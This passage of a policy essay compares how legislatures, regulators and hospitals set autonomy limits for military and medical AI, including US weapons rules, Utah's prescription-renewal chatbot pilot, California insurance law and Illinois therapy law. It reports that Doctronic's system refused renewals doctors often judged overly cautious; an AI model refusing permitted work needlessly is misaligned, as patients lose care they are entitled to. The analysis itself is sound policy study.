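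A temporary rule goes further by requiring a commander or operator, for five years after the bill becomes law, to verify every target with a second source or with data that doesn't come exclusively from AI. A drone that finds its targets after launch could hardly meet this requirement unless a person checked each one. The bill would therefore, in effect, lower most lethal systems to the approver level for those five years.

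A second source can also be wrong. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed 175 people, mostly young girls, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer. They cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blames an outdated database that still listed the building as part of a military compound. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. A database that people compiled years ago would satisfy the House bill. Requiring the second source to be recent would address the Minab problem better.

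The House bill exempts American missile defence systems, and any other defensive system designed to engage missiles, munitions or "other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. The directive has a similar exemption, but it requires an operator to supervise the weapon and allows it to fire only at objects. The bill has neither condition. It would leave the directive in force, so both conditions would still apply for now, but the department could remove them without asking Congress.

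| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee text | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The department | Congress | Congress |
| Main standard | "Appropriate" human judgment, undefined | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" | Human oversight, approval or a human in the loop |
| Checking each target | Not required | Not required, but the system must keep records | A second source, for five years |
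| Missile defence | Exempt from senior review if supervised and aimed at objects | Keeps the directive's review process | Exempt |
| Nuclear launch | No specific rule | AI may not decide | No specific rule |

The House draft of the yearly defence bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive. According to Liang, it leaves more to the Pentagon than the Senate draft does. Both chambers must pass their drafts and agree on a joint version before the president can sign it. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such rules. The separate House bill went to the Armed Services Committee in July. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026.

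The department has already set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, in an internal memo in December. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed the command two months earlier (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Senate committee also wants a command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the two branches disagree more about who sets the limits on these weapons than about whether to build them.

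### Anthropic's attempt to cap the state's choice

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but refused to let it use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the company rejected contract changes that would have removed those limits, the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit for sabotage. The department then contracted with OpenAI instead.

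Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Townhall (2026) reports that the company considered current AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. It did not refuse all military work, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The department held that the law and the chain of command limit what soldiers may do, and that a contractor shouldn't add limits of its own. NSPM-11 later made this policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a supplier therefore couldn't withdraw a deployed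 model, even over safety concerns.

The government has the better argument about whether a supplier may withdraw a system during an operation. A unit that depends on the system should not lose it because a company's board has changed its mind, and the company doesn't know what is happening on the ground. This argument doesn't apply when a supplier states before the sale what its product is fit for. A maker of lorry tyres may refuse to certify them for aircraft, and the air force may then buy other tyres.

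The phrase "any lawful use" was also a weaker limit than it sounds. American forces must obey the law of war, but no statute sets an autonomy level for weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic was in effect proposing a limit that Congress had not set. The gap in the law gave the company a reason to insist, but it doesn't give a software firm a mandate to set defence policy. If all the leading developers had demanded the same clause, they would have decided the question for the country without a vote.

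The first court rulings favoured different sides. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures because she thought the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation under a separate procurement law while it considered the company's challenge, and gave weight to the military's needs in wartime. Both rulings were provisional, and neither gave Anthropic a right to keep its contract on its own terms. Lin accepted that the department could stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

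A supplier can therefore decline to sell software for an autonomous weapon, and the Constitution probably protects it from punishment for explaining why. But the supplier can't stop the state from buying elsewhere. A statutory limit would bind the department whichever model it bought, and "any lawful use" would then exclude uses that the statute prohibited.

### The president's command and Congress's rules

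The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but it gives Congress the power to raise and fund armies and to make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the forces. Supporters of presidential control can cite Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". If Congress required a second source to confirm every target, a president might argue that Congress was directing the fighting.

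Congress can cite *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for a seizure that followed the president's orders but went beyond what Congress had authorised. The statute allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, and the orders extended this to ships coming from them. In 1952, when the Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. He added that Congress's rules for the forces may "to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions".

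Rules on which weapons the department may buy and how it must test them are the easiest for Congress to defend. The nuclear ban should also survive a legal challenge, since it leaves the launch decision with the president and only stops him from giving it to a machine. The House bill's target check comes closer to directing a campaign, but it is a general rule that applies to every operation, much like the 2005 law that limited how soldiers may interrogate prisoners. An order from Congress to spare a particular bridge would be much harder to defend. Courts often avoid such disputes, so Congress may have to enforce its rules by withholding money.

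Congress may also leave the choice to the president with very little guidance. In *Loving v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court let the president define the factors that make a soldier eligible for the death penalty because the subject was already closely linked to his duties as commander in chief. The statute had given him no criteria. A law that told the Secretary to set "appropriate" autonomy levels for weapons would therefore probably survive a non-delegation challenge, even though the same instruction for AI across the whole economy might not. This gives Congress less legal reason to be precise about weapons than about other AI systems, although weapons can do the most harm.

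### Would Germany's parliament have to decide?

In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on German participation in missions over Bosnia and the Adriatic and in Somalia. It held that the government needs the Bundestag's approval, normally in advance, before it sends armed forces on such operations. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must seek approval without delay and bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses.

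No German court has decided whether this rule extends to the autonomy of the weapons those troops carry, so any answer is an inference. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the judgment concerns the decision to send soldiers and leaves the government responsible for the details of an operation. In 1984 the court had also allowed the government to accept new American nuclear missiles on German soil without a specific statute, in line with its view in Kalkar that parliament need not make every important choice.

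Two arguments support the opposite view. The 1994 court wanted the armed forces to remain a "parliamentary army", and a weapon that selects human targets by itself changes what parliament approves when it authorises a deployment. The essential-matters doctrine might also require a statute for such a weapon, because no intrusion into a fundamental right is more severe than killing. But how far that doctrine applies to warfare abroad is unsettled.

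The 1994 rule probably doesn't require a separate vote on weapon autonomy. The Bundestag could still vote on it indirectly. When the government asks for approval of a deployment, a 2005 statute requires it to describe the capabilities of the forces it wants to send. Members may only accept or reject the request, but a majority could say it will reject any request that doesn't rule out weapons above a certain autonomy level.

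### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023 the member states told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group's drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves nearly as much room for interpretation as the American standard. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further consultations and three voted against, but the resolution isn't binding. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force, so each state still sets its own limits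 within the general law of war.

### Whether speed rules out a choice by the legislature

Defenders of executive control often point to missile defence. If a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 100 seconds to respond, which is too little time for a parliament to meet. If ten missiles arrive together, an officer who must approve every shot has ten seconds to identify each missile and decide whether to fire. The ship could be sunk if she cannot approve the shots fast enough.

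That is a good argument against human approval of every shot, but legislators can still set the rules months earlier. They can allow a ship's defences to fire by themselves at incoming missiles and drones within a certain distance, while an operator watches and can stop them. The captain then decides when the threat is serious enough to switch the system to automatic, and the system controls only the timing and order of its shots. The directive already regulates missile defence as a class of use in this way, and the House bill's exemption is a cruder version of the same technique.

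The details of the class matter because automatic defences also make mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A statute could allow automatic fire only where commanders have closed the airspace to friendly aircraft, or require better identification equipment first. The House bill simply exempts missile defence, so it sets neither condition.

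Speed is a much weaker argument for autonomy in attacks than in missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace. American forces largely set their own pace when they selected 1,000 targets in a day in Iran, and they could have chosen 500 and spent longer on each. The tank-hunting drone also usually has time to query an operator.

The best argument for this position is that an enemy can jam a drone's radio link. No one can then approve the drone's attacks, and an army whose drones must return whenever this happens may lose to one whose drones can carry on. A law can deal with this in advance too, for example by letting a drone that has lost contact attack only armoured vehicles, within an area its commander has marked, for the next 20 minutes.

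An enemy who reads the statute may adapt to it, for example by driving tanks just outside the permitted area, so some limits would have to go into a classified annex that only part of Congress examines closely. A new threat may also fit none of the classes, so Congress could keep a waiver like the present one but have it lapse after a few months unless extended.

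## Healthcare: who lets an AI system diagnose, prescribe or refuse care

American healthcare divides decisions about AI autonomy among several bodies, whereas in defence one department makes most of them. Suppose a woman with diabetes has an eye check, renews her metformin prescription and asks her insurer to pay for an operation. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that examines her eyes, because it counts as a medical device. Her state licenses the people who may prescribe. State and federal insurance rules limit how her insurer may refuse to pay, and her hospital chooses which of the permitted systems to use.

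### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices anything. On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician having to interpret the image or check the result. A clinic assistant photographs both eyes, and the software analyses the images. If it detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, it recommends another screening in 12 months.

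The company tested IDx-DR at ten primary care clinics on 900 adults with diabetes and no known eye disease. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images and retinal scans of the same patients, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these for comparison. The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, a specificity of 89.5%. The targets, set beforehand, were 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the trial in 2018, report 87.2% and 90.7% because they corrected for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients.

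The software told 25 people with the disease to come back in a year, and sent 65 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Using it may still be worthwhile, since many Americans with diabetes skip their yearly eye exam and could get a scan at their regular clinic instead.

Congress lets the FDA authorise a new type of low- or moderate-risk device if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The statute sets no autonomy level for diagnosis, but the FDA set one by authorising a device to check images for retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA doesn't require a doctor to read every image, though a clinic can still ask for that.

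In 2016 Congress made human review part of the test for whether the FDA regulates software. Software that advises a health professional can fall outside the legal definition of a device if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The exception doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach, saying it would not enforce device rules against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

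The FDA has since authorised other autonomous systems for the same eye disease, and it still judges each device by its intended use and risk. A 2022 statute also lets the agency approve planned changes to a device in advance, so a manufacturer needn't apply again for each one. Chatbots fit this approach less well than IDx-DR, which answers one question with one of two results. The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' association, wants the FDA to oversee generative AI in proportion to its risk, as it explains in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*.

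In Europe, government-designated certification bodies, many of them private companies, assess most AI medical devices. In 2022, one of them certified ChestLink, which writes the report itself when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal and leaves the other X-rays to radiologists. The AI Act's oversight duties will apply to such products from August 2028.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began letting a chatbot from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database and asks her about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, or passes the case to one of Doctronic's doctors. It is not allowed to prescribe a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

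The pilot began with 191 common drugs, including vitamin D, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs as a precaution, its co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state later removed one drug from the list, according to *Healthcare AI*, Utah's slides for its medical board.

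The legislature hasn't decided that software may renew prescriptions. In 2024 it passed SB 149, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the Department of Commerce and let it waive rules temporarily for companies in any industry. The office and the state's licensing division then signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic in October 2025. In it, the division promises not to punish this one use of AI as unlicensed practice. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), raises the autonomy level in three phases:

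1. For the first 250 patients, a licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This is the approver level.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system issues renewals by itself and doctors review every one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. The director of the AI office can also amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of only 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, officials have agreed to far less review than the original contract required, and they did not need a vote or a public rule to do so.

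### What the first results show

The state published results from the first five months in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought that decision was overly cautious in 31% of those.

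At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and in about 22 of them neither doctor would consider the information sufficient. In phase three, reviewers who sampled 5–10% of renewals would probably see only one or two of those 22. That may be enough to notice a general decline in quality, but it would do little to protect an individual patient whose renewal was a mistake.

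The evidence is also thin, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent evaluation. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from spring 2026, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which doctors and the software disagreed, and reported that the risk was minor to moderate at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found ways to misuse the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

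About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its first 12 months ended in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state has granted it. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah has meanwhile expanded the wider programme and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

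The most ambitious new pilot lets Nolla Health's AI system issue first prescriptions for acne creams to adults. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a sample is reviewed each week (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Choosing a treatment is harder than renewing one, yet Nolla's system can act alone after fewer patients than Doctronic's. The lower risk of acne creams may justify this, and the system can choose only from pre-approved treatments.

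### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to consider side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for years.

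The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors still approved every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also noted that the board is only advisory. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

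The board has good reason to complain about the procedure. Its members know what can go wrong with a renewal, and they could have questioned the drug list before patients used the system. But doctors also have a financial interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, which is a reason not to give them a veto. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, defends its role in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* by saying that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time". The department does routinely decide which professionals may do a task, but letting a machine do it is a larger step, and Utah's legislators never voted on that specifically. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

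### Federal law and the Healthy Technology Act

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner "licensed by law", and the FDA may consider Doctronic's chatbot a medical device. Doctronic says its system practises medicine, which the states regulate. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The law professor Sara Gerke raised the same questions about Nolla's acne pilot in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology.

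*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. This decision also affects how much autonomy the AI gets, because the pilot depends on it, but it is harder to challenge than a regulation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The FDA could also reverse its position at any time, which would leave Doctronic and its patients with little protection.

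The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would change federal law to let an AI system count as a licensed practitioner. A state would first have to authorise the system by statute to prescribe the drug in question, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise the system. The bill appears not to have left committee and will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

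If the bill passed, Congress would have decided that software may prescribe in principle, leaving the choice of drugs to the states and the safety assessment to the FDA. The bill doesn't specify how closely a doctor must supervise the system or whether a patient may ask for a doctor. It could also make Utah's current arrangement harder to defend, because Doctronic would need FDA authorisation and lawyers could dispute whether a contract under a general waiver law counts as authorisation by statute. The federal requirement would give state legislators a reason to vote specifically on AI prescribing, much as the essential-matters doctrine would.

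### Refusing to pay for treatment

California's legislature decided how much autonomy health insurers can give software. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary. Since the ban covers only decisions against the patient, an insurer can probably still let software approve requests. The invented American benefits law likewise let software grant benefits automatically but left refusals to humans.

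Requiring a doctor's signature would have achieved little on its own. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had formally rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process concerned payment for low-cost tests that patients had already received, and that it didn't deny anyone care.

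SB 1120 partly addresses this by requiring the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for this, but nobody can do it in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator that inspected the insurer's logs could use such figures as evidence of a violation. The law also requires insurers to open their AI tools to inspection.

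The law covers only insurers that California regulates. Federal law largely exempts employers from such state laws if they pay their staff's medical bills themselves, and most Americans with insurance through their job are in plans of this kind. Federal rules also govern the private plans within Medicare, the public insurance for older people. The agency that runs Medicare requires a clinician to review a refusal on medical grounds in those plans, and it said in 2024 that an algorithm can't replace an assessment of the individual patient. Patients in those plans therefore get similar protection, but from regulations and guidance that the agency can change more easily than California can change its statute.

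The same agency began testing AI-assisted approval of certain treatments in traditional Medicare in six states in January 2026. A clinician must confirm each refusal, but the clinician works for a contractor that earns more when it refuses more, because the agency pays it a share of the savings. Congress never voted on this scheme specifically. The agency relied on a broad power from 2010 to test new ways of paying for care.

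### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that sets different levels of autonomy for AI in different parts of a therapist's work. AI may handle appointments and bills, and it may help with notes if the therapist remains responsible. It may draft a treatment plan, but a licensed professional must review and approve it. It may not make therapeutic decisions by itself. It also may not detect a client's emotions or communicate therapeutically with the client, even under a therapist's supervision. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

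This is the clearest example so far of a legislature deciding the essential questions itself. A therapist can read the statute and know which tasks she may hand over to AI. She cannot get permission to hand over more, however good the software becomes, because the law has no waiver like Utah's.

Some evidence already supports allowing more. In a 2025 trial of the chatbot Therabot, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to use it or join a waiting list. After four weeks, users with depression reported an average 51% drop in symptoms, considerably more than people on the waiting list. But the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial therefore supports supervised use, which Illinois also prohibits, more than it supports a chatbot working alone.

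The law may also push people towards products with fewer safeguards. It targets services that amount to therapy and exempts self-help material and peer support. It probably does not cover someone discussing their depression with a general chatbot, although that chatbot may be worse at recognising danger than one a clinic would have bought.

### How a hospital could divide the work

Hospitals have to choose autonomy levels for many tasks that no statute mentions. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) show how a hospital might do this for a system that prepares patients for discharge. They developed this illustrative example with advice from two experienced practitioners, and no hospital has tested it. One agent compares medication lists, another deals with insurers and books appointments, a third drafts the patient's instructions, and a coordinating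 agent assigns the work.

Before building anything, the hospital must justify using an agent when simpler software might do. It must state in advance the improvement it expects, in this case at least 20% fewer discharge delays and medication errors over 90 patients, because otherwise almost any result could be called a success.

The hospital then sorts the system's actions into three groups:

- It may read the chart, compare medicines and look up appointments by itself.
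- It may flag discrepancies in the patient's medicines and draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them.
- It may never sign the discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change her standing medication.

The system must also stop if chart data is still missing after two hours, and it must pass conflicts between its agents to a clinician. If the hospital upgrades the model, the hospital must retest these limits and get a clinician's approval.

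This scheme is more precise than most of the laws discussed so far, and a hospital could easily move an action to a stricter group after an incident. The hospital must still follow the law, so if only a doctor may sign a discharge order, it can't put signing in the first group. Arora and colleagues leave open who in the hospital should approve the scheme. A finance director who wants empty beds and a ward doctor who has to readmit patients could reasonably disagree about which actions belong in the second group.

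| Task | Who set the level | Power | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening with IDx-DR | FDA | Federal device law | None needed before the result |
| Renewals in Utah | State AI office and licensing division, by contract | Temporary waivers under SB 149 | Approval first, then later review, then samples |
| Insurance refusals in California | Legislature | SB 1120 | A clinician decides every refusal on medical necessity |
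| Therapy in Illinois | Legislature | The 2025 therapy law | A professional conducts therapy and approves plans |
| Discharge planning (illustration) | Hospital | Its control over its own work, within the law | Varies by action |

### Can safety evidence settle the question?

Many doctors and developers want trials to determine how much autonomy a medical system gets. Medicine already uses trials to decide which drugs to allow, and they protect well against both exaggerated marketing and doctors' interest in guarding their own work. In its proposal to the state of Utah, Doctronic reports that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. If software renews prescriptions as safely as a doctor, requiring a doctor may leave some patients without medicine.

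But somebody must first decide what counts as safe enough. The IDx-DR trial set a higher bar for detecting disease than for clearing healthy people, which reflects a judgement that missing disease is the worse error. Doctronic faces a similar choice. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of its refusals too cautious. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned. The trial data can show how many patients fall into each group, but not how to weigh one group against the other.

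Someone also has to choose which doctor to compare the system with, because a careful doctor with the full medical record sets a higher standard than a busy one who renews prescriptions from a short list. In May 2026 Utah's officials considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the information the system has with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)). That is a fair way to judge whether the software makes care worse, but a less convincing reason to accept the same gaps from software, which could check a complete record every time at little extra cost.

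A trial's accuracy figures don't settle who is responsible for errors either. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability for its system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Utah's contract preserves a patient's right to sue Doctronic, but the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely because she is the named prescriber on renewals that the software issued. That is fair to a doctor who never saw the patient, but it also removes her reason to check the renewals, so preventing errors depends more on Doctronic's liability.

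Patients may also want a human even when the software is more accurate. Utah's contract lets them ask for a doctor at any point in the renewal process, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes the same right in a second pilot, with the company Legion Health. The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR gives patients no such right, though they can refuse the scan and see a specialist if they can find and afford one. Doctors who handle routine renewals have less time for sicker patients, so a legislature could reasonably guarantee the right to a human for therapy and first prescriptions but not for the tenth renewal of a blood pressure pill.

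## Regulators or legislatures: the arguments and ways to divide the decision

Illinois's legislature itself set the limits on AI in therapy, whereas Utah's left the decision about AI in prescribing to an office. Both approaches have serious defenders, who disagree partly about facts that researchers can check, such as whether legislatures can write detailed rules.

### The case for a statute

The argument for legislatures has two premises and a conclusion:

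1. An autonomy level distributes risk and responsibility, because it affects who suffers from the system's mistakes and who answers for them.
2. Choices of that kind need an electoral mandate and open debate.
3. Therefore the legislature should make them by statute.

The claim about risk is hard to deny for a system that refuses heating subsidies. Letting it act alone saves the office wages, exposes families to errors that an official might have caught, and leaves no official who answers for the individual case. But almost everything an agency does distributes risk. A manager who raises the number of files each official must finish in a day also distributes risk, and parliament can't vote on every quota. Supporters of statutes can reply that some choices distribute much more risk than others, and that German courts have long used such a scale, for instance when they treated expelling a pupil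 differently from making her repeat a year. That is a good reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that a regulator may set the level of autonomy for many less serious decisions.

Critics of the second premise say that agencies also have a mandate. *The Once and Future Legislature* (Bull, 2025) describes two versions of this view and rejects both. Elena Kagan argued as a professor that voters elect the president, who appoints and can remove the heads of agencies. Others point out that American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, so citizens can object to a particular rule without having to choose between whole programmes, as they do at an election.

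Bull answers that a president with a few hundred staff can't supervise agencies that employ more than two million people. He adds that hardly anyone knows about the comment procedure, that fewer still can write a persuasive technical comment, and that agencies have often decided before they ask. He is probably right about the people most affected, since a family waiting for heating money won't comment on a draft rule about error rates. Such a family won't follow a parliamentary committee either, but an opposition in parliament has its own reasons to look for faults and point them out on the record. Austria's opposition objected, for example, that section 18a lets the administration choose which cases to automate, although it lost the vote.

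A more serious weakness in the conclusion is that a legislature can pass a statute without deciding anything. A law that tells a regulator to set "appropriate" autonomy levels has an electoral mandate and may have followed a long debate, yet readers cannot tell from it whether a machine may refuse a claim. Legislators may even prefer such laws, partly because they escape the blame. Bull, drawing on Neomi Rao's work, adds that they can take credit when the agency succeeds and earn gratitude by helping individual constituents with its rules. The argument for legislatures therefore supports only statutes that settle at least some questions about autonomy.

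### The case for a regulator

The opposing argument also has two premises:

1. The right autonomy level depends on evidence that keeps changing.
2. Legislatures lack the time and expertise to keep up with that evidence.
3. Therefore they should delegate the choice to a regulator.

Legislatures can put too much engineering detail into a statute. An American waste law specifies the design of landfills, including two or more liners and the location of the system that collects contaminated liquid. Bull reports that this design proved impracticable and that the Environmental Protection Agency had to supplement it, at extra cost. He thinks Congress should have required a system that prevents leaks posing an unreasonable risk to health. A statute that required a click of approval before every action of an AI agent might become just as impracticable.

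Some parts of an autonomy decision depend much less on evidence, however. As with medical trials, an error rate doesn't settle whether people are entitled to have a human decide. Defenders of regulators can reply that experience also changes people's values. Lift passengers once expected an attendant, for example, but stopped caring after enough safe rides. The same may well happen with benefit claims, but that would be a reason for parliament to vote again rather than for a regulator to settle the question.

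Judging by their output, regulators have more time and expertise than legislatures. Congress passes about 50 laws a year, while agencies make about 4,000 substantive rules, according to an estimate quoted in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?* (Walters and Ash, 2023). AI may be especially hard to legislate on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals of the House's own AI task force had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress and called consensus "elusive", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

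Legislators can set the criteria for a decision without knowing the right answer themselves. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards that achieve the greatest improvement that is "technologically feasible and economically justified". The law requires a standard's benefits to exceed its burdens and lists factors to weigh, such as the product's price, the savings in running costs and any loss of usefulness. Congress didn't have to know how efficient a refrigerator can be. Bull notes that a court could strike down a standard if the department had ignored one of these factors.

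Delegating the decision also doesn't ensure that the regulator will act. Walters and Ash cite research by Jason and Susan Yackee, which found that agencies never use many of the powers Congress gives them. If a regulator makes no rule on autonomy, the choice stays with companies, so the statute should set a deadline for the rule.

### Do stricter courts produce more specific laws?

Supporters of a strict non-delegation doctrine think that if courts strike down blank authorisations, legislators will have to make the choices themselves. Walters and Ash call this the Field of Dreams theory, after the film in which a man builds a baseball field in the hope that players will come.

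Federal courts enforce the doctrine too rarely for anyone to test the theory on Congress, so Walters and Ash tested it on the states. They searched for state supreme court decisions on delegation from 1830 to 2019, and two legally trained coders read each of the 4,001 results. They kept the 1,668 cases that both coders accepted as real disputes about power given to state agencies. The courts upheld the law in about 81% of those cases.

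Walters and Ash combined these cases with the texts of laws passed in all 50 states up to 2012. A program counted sentences that have an agency as their subject and give it authority. It also measured vagueness in several ways, including by counting words such as "reasonable", "feasible" and "appropriate". Both the invented AI Office law and the Pentagon's directive on weapons depend on the word "appropriate". Walters and Ash then examined how a state's laws changed as its courts struck down more or fewer delegations, compared with other states' laws over the same years.

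By some measures, legislatures delegated a little less when courts enforced the doctrine. But the court decisions explained only about 1.5% of the variation in delegation, so nearly all the differences between states and periods were not measurably related to the doctrine. Walters and Ash also found some evidence that enforcement led to vaguer wording, the opposite of what the theory predicts. An earlier study by Jed Stiglitz, which covered 1990 to 2010, found no effect.

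The method has limits. A sentence that gives an agency a power counts as a delegation even if the next sentence tightly restricts that power, which is one reason for the separate measures of vagueness. Courts also don't strike down laws at random, and the same change in a state's politics might produce both a stricter court and a more cautious legislature. Statistical controls can reduce that problem but not remove it. Congress may respond differently from a state legislature, though Walters and Ash expect its response to be even weaker, because opponents have more chances to block a federal bill.

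The finding about vague wording is the most worrying for AI. If a court struck down a law that told an agency to set "appropriate" autonomy levels, the legislature might instead require employers to keep autonomy "reasonable" and not mention an agency. The new law would look less like a delegation but would still leave open how much autonomy is allowed.

A legislature may also fail to respond at all. In June 2021 Justice Kavanaugh let the federal public health agency's pandemic ban on evictions run for its last few weeks, although he thought the agency had no power to impose it. He said an extension would need a new law. Congressional leaders found no majority for such a law and asked the White House to extend the ban anyway. The White House did so, the Supreme Court struck the extension down, and later attempts to pass a law also failed.

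When a legislature fails to act, the effect on AI depends on what the law already allows. Under Germany's general administrative act, an official must keep deciding claims until a law permits automation, so a human stays in place if parliament is deadlocked. If an American court strikes down a regulator's limit on lending software and Congress is deadlocked, the lender chooses how much autonomy the software gets. That possibility should concern people who want Congress to decide.

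### How much detail Congress already gives

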